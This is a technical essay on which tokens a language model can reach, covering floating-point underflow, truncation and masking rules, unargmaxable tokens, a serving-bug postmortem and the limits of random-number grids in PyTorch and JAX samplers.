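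In that range, rounding to bfloat16 moves a logit by at most 0.0625, which changes its exponential by up to about 6%. If two logits move in opposite directions, the gap between them changes by up to 0.125 and the ratio of their probabilities by up to about 13%. The gap remains finite, so softmax over real numbers would still give both tokens a positive probability. Rounding the logits can help push a token's probability to zero only if its logit was already within about 0.125 of the underflow threshold.

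Greedy decoding is more sensitive to rounding. Two tokens with logits of 20.01 and 20.05 both round to 20, which creates a tie that the program has to break. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) traces most of the difference between formats to the output layer, the matrix multiplication that turns the final-layer vector into one logit per token. The paper recomputes that multiplication in float32. Extending the recomputation to earlier layers made the outputs agree less, so more precision does not always make two programs' outputs more alike.

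Rounding errors also build up before the output layer. The result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms, so two programs that add the same numbers in different orders can get different logits. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) lists other causes, such as storing the attention layers' intermediate results at lower precision, and treats their combined effect as a small error of at most $\varepsilon_{\max}$ on each logit. The numerator and denominator of the softmax then each change by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon_{\max}}$, so each probability changes by at most a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon_{\max}}$ and stays positive.

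*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) ran four models in bfloat16 under several hardware configurations and recorded the largest difference in the predicted probabilities. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, this difference averaged between 0.008 and 0.032, which is enough to make two runs produce different text. These measurements don't show what happens to rare tokens, because the largest difference mostly reflects likely tokens. The probability of C could drop from $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ to zero without affecting the largest difference.

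### The output layer of MiniMax-M1

In 2025 the company MiniMax found that the number format of the output layer could determine whether training worked. It was training a 456-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, in which one program generates answers and another recomputes the probabilities of their tokens to update the model. The two sets of probabilities should have been identical, but *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that they differed so much that the reward stopped growing.

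MiniMax checked the network layer by layer and traced most of the error to very large values in the output layer. After it switched that layer to float32, the correlation between the two sets of probabilities rose from "approximately 0.9x to 0.99x" and stayed there for the rest of training, and the reward began to grow. Smaller models of a more conventional design had not shown the problem, so it may not be common.

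The episode is good evidence that rounding near the output can distort probabilities enough to matter, but weak evidence about whether it turns them into zero. MiniMax compared the probabilities of tokens that the generating program had already picked, so none of them can have had a probability of zero in that program. Changes to the probabilities of very unlikely tokens would also barely affect a correlation.

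Float32 is not always the remedy. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) sampled 32 answers per question and recomputed their token probabilities with the same weights. The two sets of probabilities agreed much better in float16 than in bfloat16, as expected from float16's three additional significand bits, which round logits more finely. But float16 also has the narrowest range of the formats in the table, so it loses tokens C and D if the program also uses it for softmax. *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026), which compares hardware from different manufacturers, warns that higher precision is "not a safe default" for matching a model that was run in bfloat16.

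### Finding the format and the gaps in a real program

A language model can run in a mix of number formats, and the mix can vary between programs. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* compares vLLM, a program for generating text quickly, with Hugging Face Transformers, a library often used for training. The two can differ in the formats of their parameters, stored values and running sums, and in where they convert between formats. To apply the thresholds, one therefore has to check the code for the format in which the program computes exponentials, and then for any narrower format in which it passes the probabilities to the sampler. People usually quote the format of the model's weights, but that doesn't determine either of these formats.

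The other quantity to find is the gap. Anyone who can run the model can record its logits at the step in question and compare the token's gap with the threshold. Even without a measurement, the top token's probability gives a minimum for the average gap. Let the top token have probability $P$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. The other tokens share $1-P$ between them, and the average logarithm of their probabilities cannot exceed the logarithm of their average. Their average gap is therefore at least

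$$\ln \frac{P\,(V-1)}{1-P}$$

With 100,000 tokens and a top probability of 99.9%, this comes to 18.4, which exceeds the float16 threshold of 17.3. At least one token must therefore underflow if the program computes softmax in float16. With the same number of tokens, this happens whenever the top probability is above about 99.7%. Models do produce probabilities close to this level for long stretches. For example, MiniMax's model did so when it got stuck in a repetitive loop, so MiniMax made its program stop generating after 3,000 consecutive tokens with probabilities above 99%.

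The same argument is almost useless for float32, because it would force a zero only if the top token's probability were within about $7 \times 10^{-41}$ of 1. At a temperature of 1, a float32 softmax produces a zero only if a token's logit is extremely far below the highest logit, and only inspecting the logits can show whether such a token exists. It is probably safest to assume that a float32 softmax gives a token a nonzero probability unless someone has measured a gap above the threshold.

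### How theorists handle exact zeros

Proofs about what neural networks can express raise a version of the same problem, since they sometimes need values of exactly 0 or 1. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) studies recurrent networks that write correctly nested brackets up to a fixed depth. The network must remember each open bracket until it closes it, however many steps that takes. It controls its memory with the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which over real numbers lies strictly between 0 and 1. A memory cell that multiplied its contents by slightly less than 1 at every step would eventually lose them.

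Hewitt and his co-authors therefore define a finite-precision sigmoid that equals exactly 1 when $x$ is above some number $\beta$ and exactly 0 when $x$ is below $-\beta$. They say this reflects how software such as PyTorch behaves. That is broadly right, but in practice the two cutoffs are not symmetrical. Float32 can represent numbers much closer to 0 than to 1, so a program that computes the formula directly in float32 returns 1 from about $x = 16.6$ but does not return 0 until about $x = -88.7$, where $e^{-x}$ overflows.

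They still use softmax for the token probabilities and treat its outputs as always positive. A network that gives every string a positive probability would seem to generate every string, including badly nested ones, so they use a threshold. For a chosen $\varepsilon > 0$, they count a string only if each of its tokens has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, given the tokens before it. The network generates a language if, for some $\varepsilon$, the strings that count are exactly the strings of that language.

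With $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$, tokens A, B and C in the five-token example would pass, but D and E would not. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-50}$, all five would pass. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that one network therefore generates different languages depending on $\varepsilon$, and that a softmax network generates every string if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. They apply the threshold to single tokens because the probability of a whole string approaches zero as it gets longer, so a threshold on whole strings would exclude every long text. The number format's underflow threshold resembles $\varepsilon$, but a token below $\varepsilon$ still has a positive probability, whereas the program can no longer pick a token whose probability underflows.

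More recent work lets the token probabilities themselves be zero. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) studies transformers in which every number comes from a finite set of floating-point values. It proves that such a transformer can reproduce the language model of any partially ordered automaton, a machine with finitely many states that never returns to a state it has left. One example forbids a certain symbol before the first "a" and another after it. The automaton's language model gives a forbidden symbol a probability of exactly zero, which an idealised softmax with finite logits could only approach.

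The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Its number system includes minus infinity, whose exponential is exactly zero. Li and Cotterell trained transformers on this example, and the best run reached 100% accuracy. However, they counted a prediction as correct whenever the automaton allowed the predicted symbol, so the test did not check whether forbidden symbols had zero probability.

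They also use the fact that a softmax in a fixed format can have only a limited number of non-zero outputs, since the outputs add up to at most 1 and each non-zero output is at least the smallest positive number the format can represent. By their formula, the limit for float16 is about 16.8 million. This is well over a hundred times a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, so the limit alone does not force any token's probability to zero. It matters more for attention layers, which apply softmax to the positions in a text, because a long enough text could have more positions than the limit.

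A transformer can carry out complicated computations even at low precision. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) construct transformers that simulate any Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, up to a chosen number of steps. They round the values inside the network and the attention weights, and argue that bfloat16 is precise enough for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens. Their transformers always output the token with the highest logit, without computing token probabilities that could underflow to zero. Each prompt therefore has exactly one reachable output, regardless of precision.

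## Checking what the decoding rule excludes

After a float32 softmax, four of the five example tokens still have a positive probability. The decoding rule then determines which of them the sampler may pick. Most rules discard far more tokens than the number format does, and some leave only token A at common settings.

### What each rule keeps

*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) compares the most widely used rules. All of them except the mask, which I define last, truncate the distribution, meaning they discard the less likely tokens. The program then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

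- Greedy decoding keeps only the token with the highest logit.
- Top-k keeps the $k$ most likely tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, adds up probabilities from the most likely token downwards and stops once the total reaches $p$.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the highest probability.
- Top-nσ keeps every token whose logit is within $n$ standard deviations of the highest logit.
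- A token mask removes the tokens on a list by setting their logits to minus infinity.

Applied to the idealised probabilities at a temperature of 1, the rules keep these tokens:

| Rule | Setting | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | none | A |
| Top-k | $k = 2$ | A, B |
| Top-k | $k = 40$ | A, B, C, D, E |
| Top-p | 0.9 | A |
| Top-p | 0.999 | A, B |
| Min-p | 0.05 | A |
| Top-nσ | $n = 1$ | A, B, C, D |
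| Mask | A on the list | B, C, D, E |

Top-p at 0.9 keeps only A because A's probability of 0.993 exceeds 0.9. At 0.999 it also keeps B, and the two probabilities add up to about 0.99999998, so C would survive only if $p$ were higher than that. Min-p limits the logit gap $g$, since a token's probability divided by the highest one is $e^{-g}$. A fraction of 0.05 therefore discards every token with a gap above about 3. Top-nσ keeps D, whose probability is about $10^{-13}$, only because E's very large gap raises the standard deviation to about 40. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one such outlier would affect the standard deviation far less.

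A program may truncate without its user asking it to. According to La Rosa, the server in llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, defaults to a top-k of 40, a top-p of 0.95 and a min-p of 0.05. With those defaults, A is the only reachable token of the five.

### How temperature brings tokens back

Temperature discards nothing in the idealised model. It divides every logit gap by $T$:

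$$p_i = \frac{e^{-g_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-g_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 shrinks the gaps, so it can restore a token whose probability had underflowed to zero. Token E has a gap of 110, just over the float32 threshold of about 104. At a temperature of 1.06, its gap shrinks to 103.8 and its probability becomes positive. In float16, C's probability becomes positive at a temperature of about 1.04 and D's at about 1.73.

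Even at a temperature of 2, E has a probability of about $1.2 \times 10^{-24}$, so a program making a billion draws per second would need 26 million years on average to pick it. A temperature of exactly zero would mean dividing by zero, so programs treat it as greedy decoding.

The order in which a program applies temperature and truncation can determine whether a token is reachable. At a temperature of 3, A has a probability of 0.84 and B has 0.16. If the program applies top-p at 0.9 after the temperature, it keeps both tokens and picks B about once in six draws. If it applies top-p first, A's probability alone exceeds 0.9, so B becomes unreachable. La Rosa notes that llama.cpp truncates first by default. The order doesn't matter for top-k or top-nσ, because changing the temperature neither reorders the tokens nor changes how many standard deviations separate them.

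### Truncation over a whole text

Top-p sampling can produce a text only if it keeps every token in that text, and at each step it keeps at least a share $p$ of the probability. If the idealised model writes $n$ tokens from its full distribution, the chance that top-p would have kept them all is at least $p^n$. For 100 tokens, this lower bound is about 90% when $p$ is 0.999, but only 0.003% when $p$ is 0.9. The actual chance is usually higher, because the last token that top-p adds often takes the total well past $p$. Still, a setting of 0.9 can make many of the model's ordinary texts unreachable.

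Truncation makes the strings that remain possible more likely, because the program rescales the kept probabilities at every step. Over 100 tokens, top-p at 0.9 can multiply a string's probability by up to about 38,000. At a fixed temperature, truncation either makes a given string impossible or leaves it at least as likely as before. A developer who truncates to prevent a rare harmful answer should check whether that answer is still possible.

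### Tokens that can never score highest

Greedy decoding is the most extreme form of truncation. It gives all the probability to one token, even when several tie for the highest score, as *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes. Under this rule, some tokens may be unreachable for every prompt because the network can never give them the highest logit.

The cause is the arrangement of the output vectors $u_i$, whose dot products with the final-layer vector $h$ are the logits. Suppose that these vectors have only two dimensions and that there are four tokens, W at (0, 4), X at (−4, −2), Y at (4, −2) and Z at (0, 1):

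```
            W
           / \
          /   \
         /  Z  \
        /       \
       /         \
      X-----------Y
```

The triangle is the convex hull of the four points, meaning the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Z lies inside it, and its vector is a weighted average of the other three:

$$u_Z = \tfrac{1}{2}u_W + \tfrac{1}{4}u_X + \tfrac{1}{4}u_Y$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with $h$ gives the same relation between the logits. Z's logit is always half of W's plus a quarter of X's and a quarter of Y's. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers averaged, so at least one of the other tokens always has a logit at least as high as Z's. For example, W has the highest logit when $h$ points straight up, and X and Y tie for the highest when it points straight down. The same argument works in any number of dimensions.

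Z still has a positive softmax probability. With these vectors, that probability is highest when $h$ is about (0, 0.116), where Z has 26% and W has 37%. Sampling from the full distribution would then pick Z about once in four draws, and top-k with $k = 2$ would keep it, but greedy decoding can never produce it.

Some output layers also add a fixed number, called a bias, to each token's logit. If Z had a bias of 1 and the others had none, Z would have the highest logit whenever $h$ was close to zero. A test based only on the convex hull can therefore give the wrong answer for a model with biases.

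### Searching for such tokens in real models

Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, proved the convex-hull result and looked for its effects in small language models. They trained two recurrent designs on Wikipedia text, with output vectors of 50, 100 and 200 dimensions. For each model, they sorted the words into interior and non-interior sets and recorded the highest probability each word reached in the training text. They then averaged these maximums for the top 500 words in each set.

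In the simpler design with 50 dimensions, the average probability was 0.004% for interior words and 44.3% for the others. With 200 dimensions, the averages were 0.113% and 99.0%. A model that counted three-word sequences gave the interior words far higher probabilities (20.7% and 12.5%), so unpredictability alone doesn't explain their low probabilities in the simpler design.

Those numbers are good evidence that some words had limited probabilities, but weaker evidence of how many did. An exact test was too slow, so Demeter and colleagues used an approximate one and set its main parameter to the lowest value at which it labelled at least 1,000 words as interior, which guaranteed a substantial count in every model. In the more powerful design at 200 dimensions, the words labelled interior also had an average maximum probability of 40.0%. A true interior word can never exceed 50%, because another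 word must be at least as likely, so an average that close to the limit probably means the test mislabelled some words.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, replaced the approximation with an exact test that includes biases. They call a token unargmaxable if no input can make it the highest-scoring one. The test works like this for a chosen token:

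1. Use the token's own output vector as a trial value of $h$ and find which token wins.
2. If another token wins, reflect $h$ across the boundary where the two tokens tie, and try again.
3. If the chosen token still has not won after 2,500 attempts, write down the condition that it beats each of the other tokens. Every condition is a linear inequality in $h$.
4. Give the inequalities to a linear-programming solver, which either finds an $h$ that satisfies them all or proves that none exists.

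The researchers limited each entry of $h$ to between −100 and 100, since real networks do not produce arbitrarily large values. Of 150 public models, 13 had unargmaxable tokens, and all 13 were translation models from Helsinki NLP. None of the seven language models, which included GPT-2 and BERT, had any. The affected tokens were mostly single characters or fragments of garbled text. Only two were word stems, "erecti" and most of the Russian word for "preliminary".

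This is strong evidence that the problem is rare, at least in models of that period. More dimensions also make it rarer. Grivas and colleagues expected a randomly initialised output layer with 10,000 tokens to have no unargmaxable tokens beyond about 30 dimensions, and language models have hundreds or thousands.

Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that an output layer with only two dimensions can give the most likely token its correct probability to any precision, however large the vocabulary. Placing the output vectors around a circle lets every token win, because each vector is then a corner of the hull. But with 100,000 tokens on a circle of radius 1, $h$ would need a length of about 2.5 billion to put the winning token's logit 5 above its neighbours'. The logits would be about as large, and float32 can represent only multiples of 256 near that size, so they would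 tie.

Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that a token will ever win in practice, because the network may not learn to produce the required $h$. Godey and Artzi invented a language in which every text repeats a single symbol. A transformer can represent this language for any vocabulary size. Their model, which had 576-dimensional vectors, learned the language when there were few symbols, but with 131,072 symbols it failed at every learning rate they tried. They attribute this to the output layer, which passes only a small part of the training signal back to the rest of the network.

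### Why an output layer overrates some tokens

Developers truncate the distribution because it gives too much probability to bad tokens. Softmax itself allows those probabilities to be arbitrarily small, but the output layer's limited number of dimensions can prevent this.

Suppose the correct next-token probabilities in the four-token example are 1/2 for W, 1/4 each for X and Y, and 0 for Z. To get W, X and Y in the right proportions, the network has to use the $h$ that gives Z 26%. W then falls to 37% and X and Y to 18% each, so Z is more likely than X or Y even though its correct probability is 0. If the output vectors stayed fixed, training would also push the network towards this $h$, because it minimises the usual loss.

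*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) states the general result using a table of log-probabilities, with a row for every context and a column for every token. A model with $d$ dimensions produces a table of rank at most $d + 1$, where rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a linear combination of the others. If the table of correct log-probabilities has a higher rank, the model must be wrong in at least one context. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

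Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, use errors of this kind to explain why truncation works. Let $p_i$ be the model's probability for token $i$ and $p_i^*$ the correct one, and suppose the model never underestimates a log-probability by more than $\delta$. Every other token $j$ then has $p_j \geq e^{-\delta} p_j^*$. Since the probabilities add up to 1,

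$$p_i = 1 - \sum_{j \neq i} p_j \;\leq\; 1 - e^{-\delta}(1 - p_i^*) \;\leq\; p_i^* + (1 - e^{-\delta})$$

The model therefore can't overestimate any token's probability by more than $1 - e^{-\delta}$. If the program discards every token at or below that threshold, every token it keeps has a correct probability above zero. If $\delta$ is 0.01, the threshold is also about 0.01, so in the five-token example the program would discard B, C, D and E, even if B's probability of 0.0067 were correct.

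This argument's weakness is that nobody knows $\delta$. The model's own lowest log-probability gives an upper limit, but for the five tokens that limit is 110, and the matching threshold is so close to 1 that it would discard everything. Finlayson and colleagues also acknowledge that the "true" distribution of a natural language is not a clear idea, and they use the distribution behind internet text as a stand-in.

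A threshold also cannot fix the four-token example, because any threshold that removes Z at 26% also removes X and Y at 18%. Finlayson and colleagues therefore propose a second test, which uses the output vectors. The program rejects a token if some distribution gives it zero probability, has the same average output vector as the model's distribution, and stays within the limit set by $\delta$. With $\delta$ at 0.5, this test rejects Z and keeps the other three tokens.

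They tested the method on GPT-2, using a simplified version to save time. Human judges preferred its text only slightly to that of a comparable threshold rule, by 43% to 38% at one setting and 48% to 47% at another, with the rest ties. Better evidence that the bottleneck matters is that, on an automatic measure, the text became more similar to human writing as they used more of the information in the output vectors.

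### Whether truncation is needed

The bottleneck may have little effect on the most likely tokens. In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove that even a randomly initialised output layer can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of top tokens. Their tests on random and trained layers support this, and they question whether the bottleneck significantly limits language models. However, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes it as partly limiting what models can express in practice.

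These positions are compatible if most of the error falls on unlikely tokens. A model could then be accurate about the probabilities of A and B but quite wrong about those of C, D and E. This would hardly matter in ordinary use, but rare outputs depend on unlikely tokens, so their computed probabilities would be less reliable.

Truncation's practical benefits depend on the temperature. La Rosa tested thirteen models on school mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Without truncation, six of the models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions as the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, while the other seven lost at most 10. The six more often rambled until they reached the length limit, or never stated an answer, but they did not give more wrong answers.

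Long answers are more likely to go wrong because the program has to avoid a bad token at every step. If each step had a 0.1% chance of picking a token that derailed the text, a 1,000-token answer would have a 63% chance of containing at least one.

Four of the six models also ran with truncation. At temperature 1.3, every truncation rule improved their accuracy, and the best rule in each case brought it back to within six points of its level at 0.7. At 0.7 and 1.0, no rule clearly improved accuracy in the six stable models that La Rosa tested with truncation, and the largest gain was 3.3 points. The study used only 50 questions per task and models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. Vendors' default temperatures are mostly between 0.6 and 1.0. At those settings, you can probably learn little from a model's benchmark scores about whether its program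 truncates, even though truncation can remove most of the vocabulary at each step.

### Why masking a token does not remove its meaning

A mask gives a token a probability of exactly zero at every temperature, but it may not keep a word out of the output, because the same text usually has several tokenisations. A program that masks the token "Darwin" can still write "Dar" and then "win". If it masks those two as well, it can still spell the name from single letters, provided they are in the vocabulary. Masking the letters too would make most other English words impossible.

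Grivas and colleagues found a similar case in word stems that are unargmaxable, meaning they can never be the most probable token. Greedy decoding therefore excludes them, just as a mask would. The researchers expected this to have little effect on translations because the model could write the same words with other tokens.

A program can block an exact string more thoroughly by checking the text instead of the tokens. At each step, it masks any token that would complete the forbidden string, however the earlier text was split into tokens. This stops "Darwin", but not "Darwln", "the man who wrote *On the Origin of Species*" or the name in Russian. A dangerous instruction can be worded in even more ways than a name, and a list of tokens or strings cannot cover them all.

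Masking a token also makes the other tokens more likely, because the program redistributes the masked token's probability among them. If it masks A in the five-token example, B becomes the top token and every remaining gap shrinks by 5. C's gap falls to 13, so C's probability becomes positive even in float16. If the program masks both A and B, the gaps shrink by 18 instead. E's gap falls to 92, which is below the float32 threshold, so the model can now produce E, whose probability float32 had rounded to zero.

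### When the serving program has a fault

A program may fail to keep the tokens that its settings specify. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that lowered the quality of answers from Claude models in August and September 2025. Two of the faults changed which tokens the models could produce.

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. The configuration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare. Some answers to English questions had Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected three models, one of them until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

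The other fault removed the most likely token. Claude normally uses top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999, which requires sorting probabilities spread across many chips. The models computed these probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler, which translates the code for the chips, converted some operations to float32 to save time. As a result, operations that should have identified the same token as the most likely sometimes identified different ones, and the most likely token could be dropped. Anthropic had first noticed this in December 2024, at a temperature of zero, and had added a workaround.

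In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the sampling code and removed a workaround that had been hiding a deeper fault. The program used a fast, approximate version of top-k, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. For some batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. It switched to an exact top-k and moved some operations to float32.

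In the five-token example, dropping A has the same effect as masking it. B's probability rises from about 1 in 149 to about 99.9998%, with no change to the model's weights. If there is no other truncation, C's probability rises from 1 in 66 million to about 1 in 440,000.

Anyone checking which tokens a program can produce therefore has to test the program as it runs for users. Even that can be difficult, because the top-k fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

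## Checking what the random draw can pick

With a float32 softmax and no truncation, tokens A to D in the five-token example all keep positive weights. The sampler still has to pick one of them using random numbers, which come in steps of a fixed size. In PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, a function in the source file *TransformationHelper.h* makes a random float32 number between 0 and 1 by taking 24 random bits, reading them as a whole number and dividing by $2^{24}$. The result is always a multiple of $2^{-24}$, or about $6.0 \times 10^{-8}$, and ranges from exactly 0 to $1 - 2^{-24}$. For float64 the same function uses 53 bits, and for bfloat16 only 8, which leaves 256 possible values.

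Token C has a probability of $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$, about a quarter of one step on the 24-bit grid. Whether the program can ever pick C depends on how the sampler uses the grid.

### Adding up the probabilities

The simplest sampler uses one random number for each token it writes. znculee, in *Gumbel-Max Trick*, describes the method, known as inverse cumulative sampling:

1. Put the vocabulary in a fixed order and compute the running total of the probabilities.
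2. Draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1.
3. Pick the first token whose running total is at least $u$.

Over real numbers, each token covers a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, so the sampler picks it with exactly that probability. In float32, some of those stretches have zero length. Numbers just below 1 are $2^{-24}$ apart, so adding $10^{-8}$ to a running total there leaves it unchanged. If the program adds the example's probabilities in the order A, B, C, D, E, the total is 0.9933 after A, rounds to exactly 1 after B, and is still 1 after C and D. Every possible $u$ therefore leads to A or B, and the sampler can never pick C, even though its stored probability is positive.

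Top-p sorts tokens from most to least likely. A program that keeps this order adds the rare tokens last, when the running total is largest and rounding is most likely to erase them. Adding from least to most likely preserves the small numbers in the total, but $u$ can still miss them because it only takes multiples of $2^{-24}$. C's stretch, for example, runs from about $9 \times 10^{-14}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ and contains no such multiple.

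A draw of exactly 0 causes a different error. In the reversed order, E comes first with a stored probability of zero. Its running total of 0 is at least as large as the draw, so the rule in step 3 picks E about once in 17 million draws. Changing "at least" to "more than" makes the rule pick D instead, and D then comes up about 640,000 times too often. In *Bad behavior of `.multinomial()` function?*, wouter reported that an older GPU version of PyTorch's sampler made this kind of mistake, sometimes picking entries whose probability was zero.

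Many small losses can also add up. Suppose the last 50,000 tokens in the order each have a probability of $10^{-8}$, which sums to 0.05%. If the program adds them one at a time to a total near 1, the total never changes, so all 0.05% is lost. The final total is then 0.9995, and the code needs a rule for any $u$ above that. Programs that add numbers in parallel lose less, because they first combine small numbers with one another. Computing the total and $u$ in float64 would make both C and D pickable.

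### Adding noise to the logits

Running totals are slow to compute for many requests at once, so many programs use the Gumbel-max trick instead. It needs a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary:

1. For each token $i$, draw $u_i$ between 0 and 1.
2. Turn it into noise with $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$.
3. Add the noise to the token's logit.
4. Pick the token with the highest result.

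This works because $-\log u_i$ behaves like a random waiting time with an exponential distribution. Dividing it by $p_i$ gives a wait that is shorter, on average, for likelier tokens. The token with the highest noisy logit is the one with the shortest wait, and the chance that this is token $i$ is

$$\int_0^\infty p_i e^{-p_i t} \prod_{j \neq i} e^{-p_j t}\, dt = p_i$$

since the probabilities add up to 1. The method can start from logits, so it doesn't matter that E's exponential underflows in a float32 softmax. But the noise has limits of its own. On the 24-bit grid, the highest $u_i$ is $1 - 2^{-24}$, and Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Masked Diffusion Models Are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, calculate that the noise therefore cannot exceed 16.64. With float64 the ceiling is 36.74.

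C's logit is 18 lower than A's, and the highest noise C can get is 16.64, so the sampler can pick C over A only if A's noise is below −1.36. C gets its highest noise with a probability of $2^{-24}$, and A's noise falls that low about 2% of the time. The product is about $1.2 \times 10^{-9}$, and the other grid values add almost nothing to it. C should come up once in 66 million draws, but this sampler picks it about once in 800 million.

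The sampler never picks D as long as the program excludes exact zeros. The lowest positive value on the grid gives a noise of −2.81, so two tokens' noises can differ by at most about 19.4, which is too little to close D's gap of 30 with A.

More generally, let $g$ be a token's gap to a top token that holds nearly all the probability, and let $r = e^g / 2^{24}$. The grid multiplies the token's true probability by about $r/(e^r - 1)$. This factor is close to 1 for small gaps and then collapses within a few units:

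| Logit gap | True probability | Probability on the 24-bit grid |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | $8.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | $8.0 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 16 | $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $8.5 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 17 | $4.1 \times 10^{-8}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 18 | $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 19 | $5.6 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| 20 | $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0 |

These figures assume that no $u_i$ is exactly 0 or exactly 1. A value of 0 makes the noise minus infinity, which rules that token out for one step. If this happens to A, the draw usually picks the next most likely token. The effect is negligible in the example, where B already has 0.7%. But if all tokens other than A together held only $10^{-8}$, the zeros would raise their combined share to at least $6 \times 10^{-8}$.

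A value of exactly 1 is far worse, because the noise becomes infinite and the token wins whatever its logit. If the grid included 1 with the same chance as any other value, this would happen about once in 168 steps with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and every page of text would contain a few tokens picked uniformly at random. Programmers therefore keep $u_i$ away from the ends, sometimes by a wide margin. A program that restricted $u_i$ to the range from $10^{-7}$ to 0.999 would cap the noise at 6.9, and a token with a gap above 9.7 could never be picked. When one token has nearly all the probability, this excludes every token with a probability below about 1 in 16,000.

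JAX, Google's numerical computing library, documents these limits in unusual detail. Its categorical sampler uses the Gumbel-max trick, and by default, in float32, it gives biased results for events with a probability below about $10^{-7}$. A "high" mode lowers that limit to about $10^{-14}$ and roughly doubles the computation needed for sampling. The documentation of the noise function gives maximum noise values of about 16 by default and about 32 in high mode, which match these limits because $e^{-16}$ is about $10^{-7}$ and $e^{-32}$ is about $10^{-14}$.

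By these limits, C is in the biased range in the default mode. A ceiling of 16 corresponds to a grid of about $2^{-23}$, which would give C a chance of only about $5 \times 10^{-11}$. High mode should pick both C and D at close to their correct rates. E is out of range in both modes.

### The exponential race in PyTorch

PyTorch's function for drawing from a list of weights is `torch.multinomial`. According to its documentation, PyTorch's *torch.multinomial*, the weights must be finite and non-negative and can't all be zero, but they need not add up to 1. The forum thread *Strange behavior with torch.multinomial and seeding of the random generator* spells out in a few lines of code how it makes a single draw:

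1. Draw an exponential random number $e_i$ for each weight $w_i$.
2. Divide, to get $w_i / e_i$.
3. Pick the largest result.

This is the Gumbel-max trick without the outer logarithm. The logarithm of $w_i/e_i$ is $\log w_i$ plus Gumbel noise, and taking logarithms doesn't change which number is largest. Unlike the Gumbel version, the race starts from probabilities, so a token that softmax has rounded to zero scores zero, below every token with a positive weight.

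The race also has a ceiling if $e_i$ cannot get arbitrarily close to zero. The PyTorch source file contains two formulas for exponential numbers, one for GPUs and one for CPUs. On a GPU, the random generator returns a value $u$ greater than 0 and at most 1. The usual formula, $-\log u$, would give exactly 0 when $u$ is 1. The code therefore replaces the logarithm with $-2^{-24}$ when $u$ is at least $1 - 2^{-24}$, so the smallest exponential number in float32 is $2^{-24}$. According to a comment in the code, this value must not underflow when converted to a half-precision format, and $2^{-24}$ is the smallest positive number in float16.

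With this floor, C is about as rare as in the Gumbel sampler. C wins only if A's exponential number is more than $e^{18}$ times C's. If C draws the minimum, A must draw more than 3.9, which happens about 2% of the time. For D to win, A would have to draw more than 637,000, even if D drew the minimum. No float32 value of $u$ allows that, since the smallest positive float32 number has a logarithm of about −103.

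The formula for ordinary processors is $-\log(1-u)$, with no floor. A comment above the two formulas reads that they "must be investigated and unified!!!" If $u$ is exactly 0, so is the exponential number, and any positive weight divided by it is infinite. With the 24-bit grid and 100,000 tokens, this would produce the random winner about every 168 steps, as a $u$ of exactly 1 would in the Gumbel sampler. With the 53-bit grid it would take about 90 billion steps, so the danger depends on which grid the calling code uses.

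Some installations use neither formula. The CPU code quoted in *Bug in torch.multinomial*, another forum thread, calls an exponential generator from Intel's maths library and passes it a small offset named `eps`. An offset prevents division by zero, but if it is tiny, a token assigned the minimum value still gets an enormous score and is almost certainly picked.

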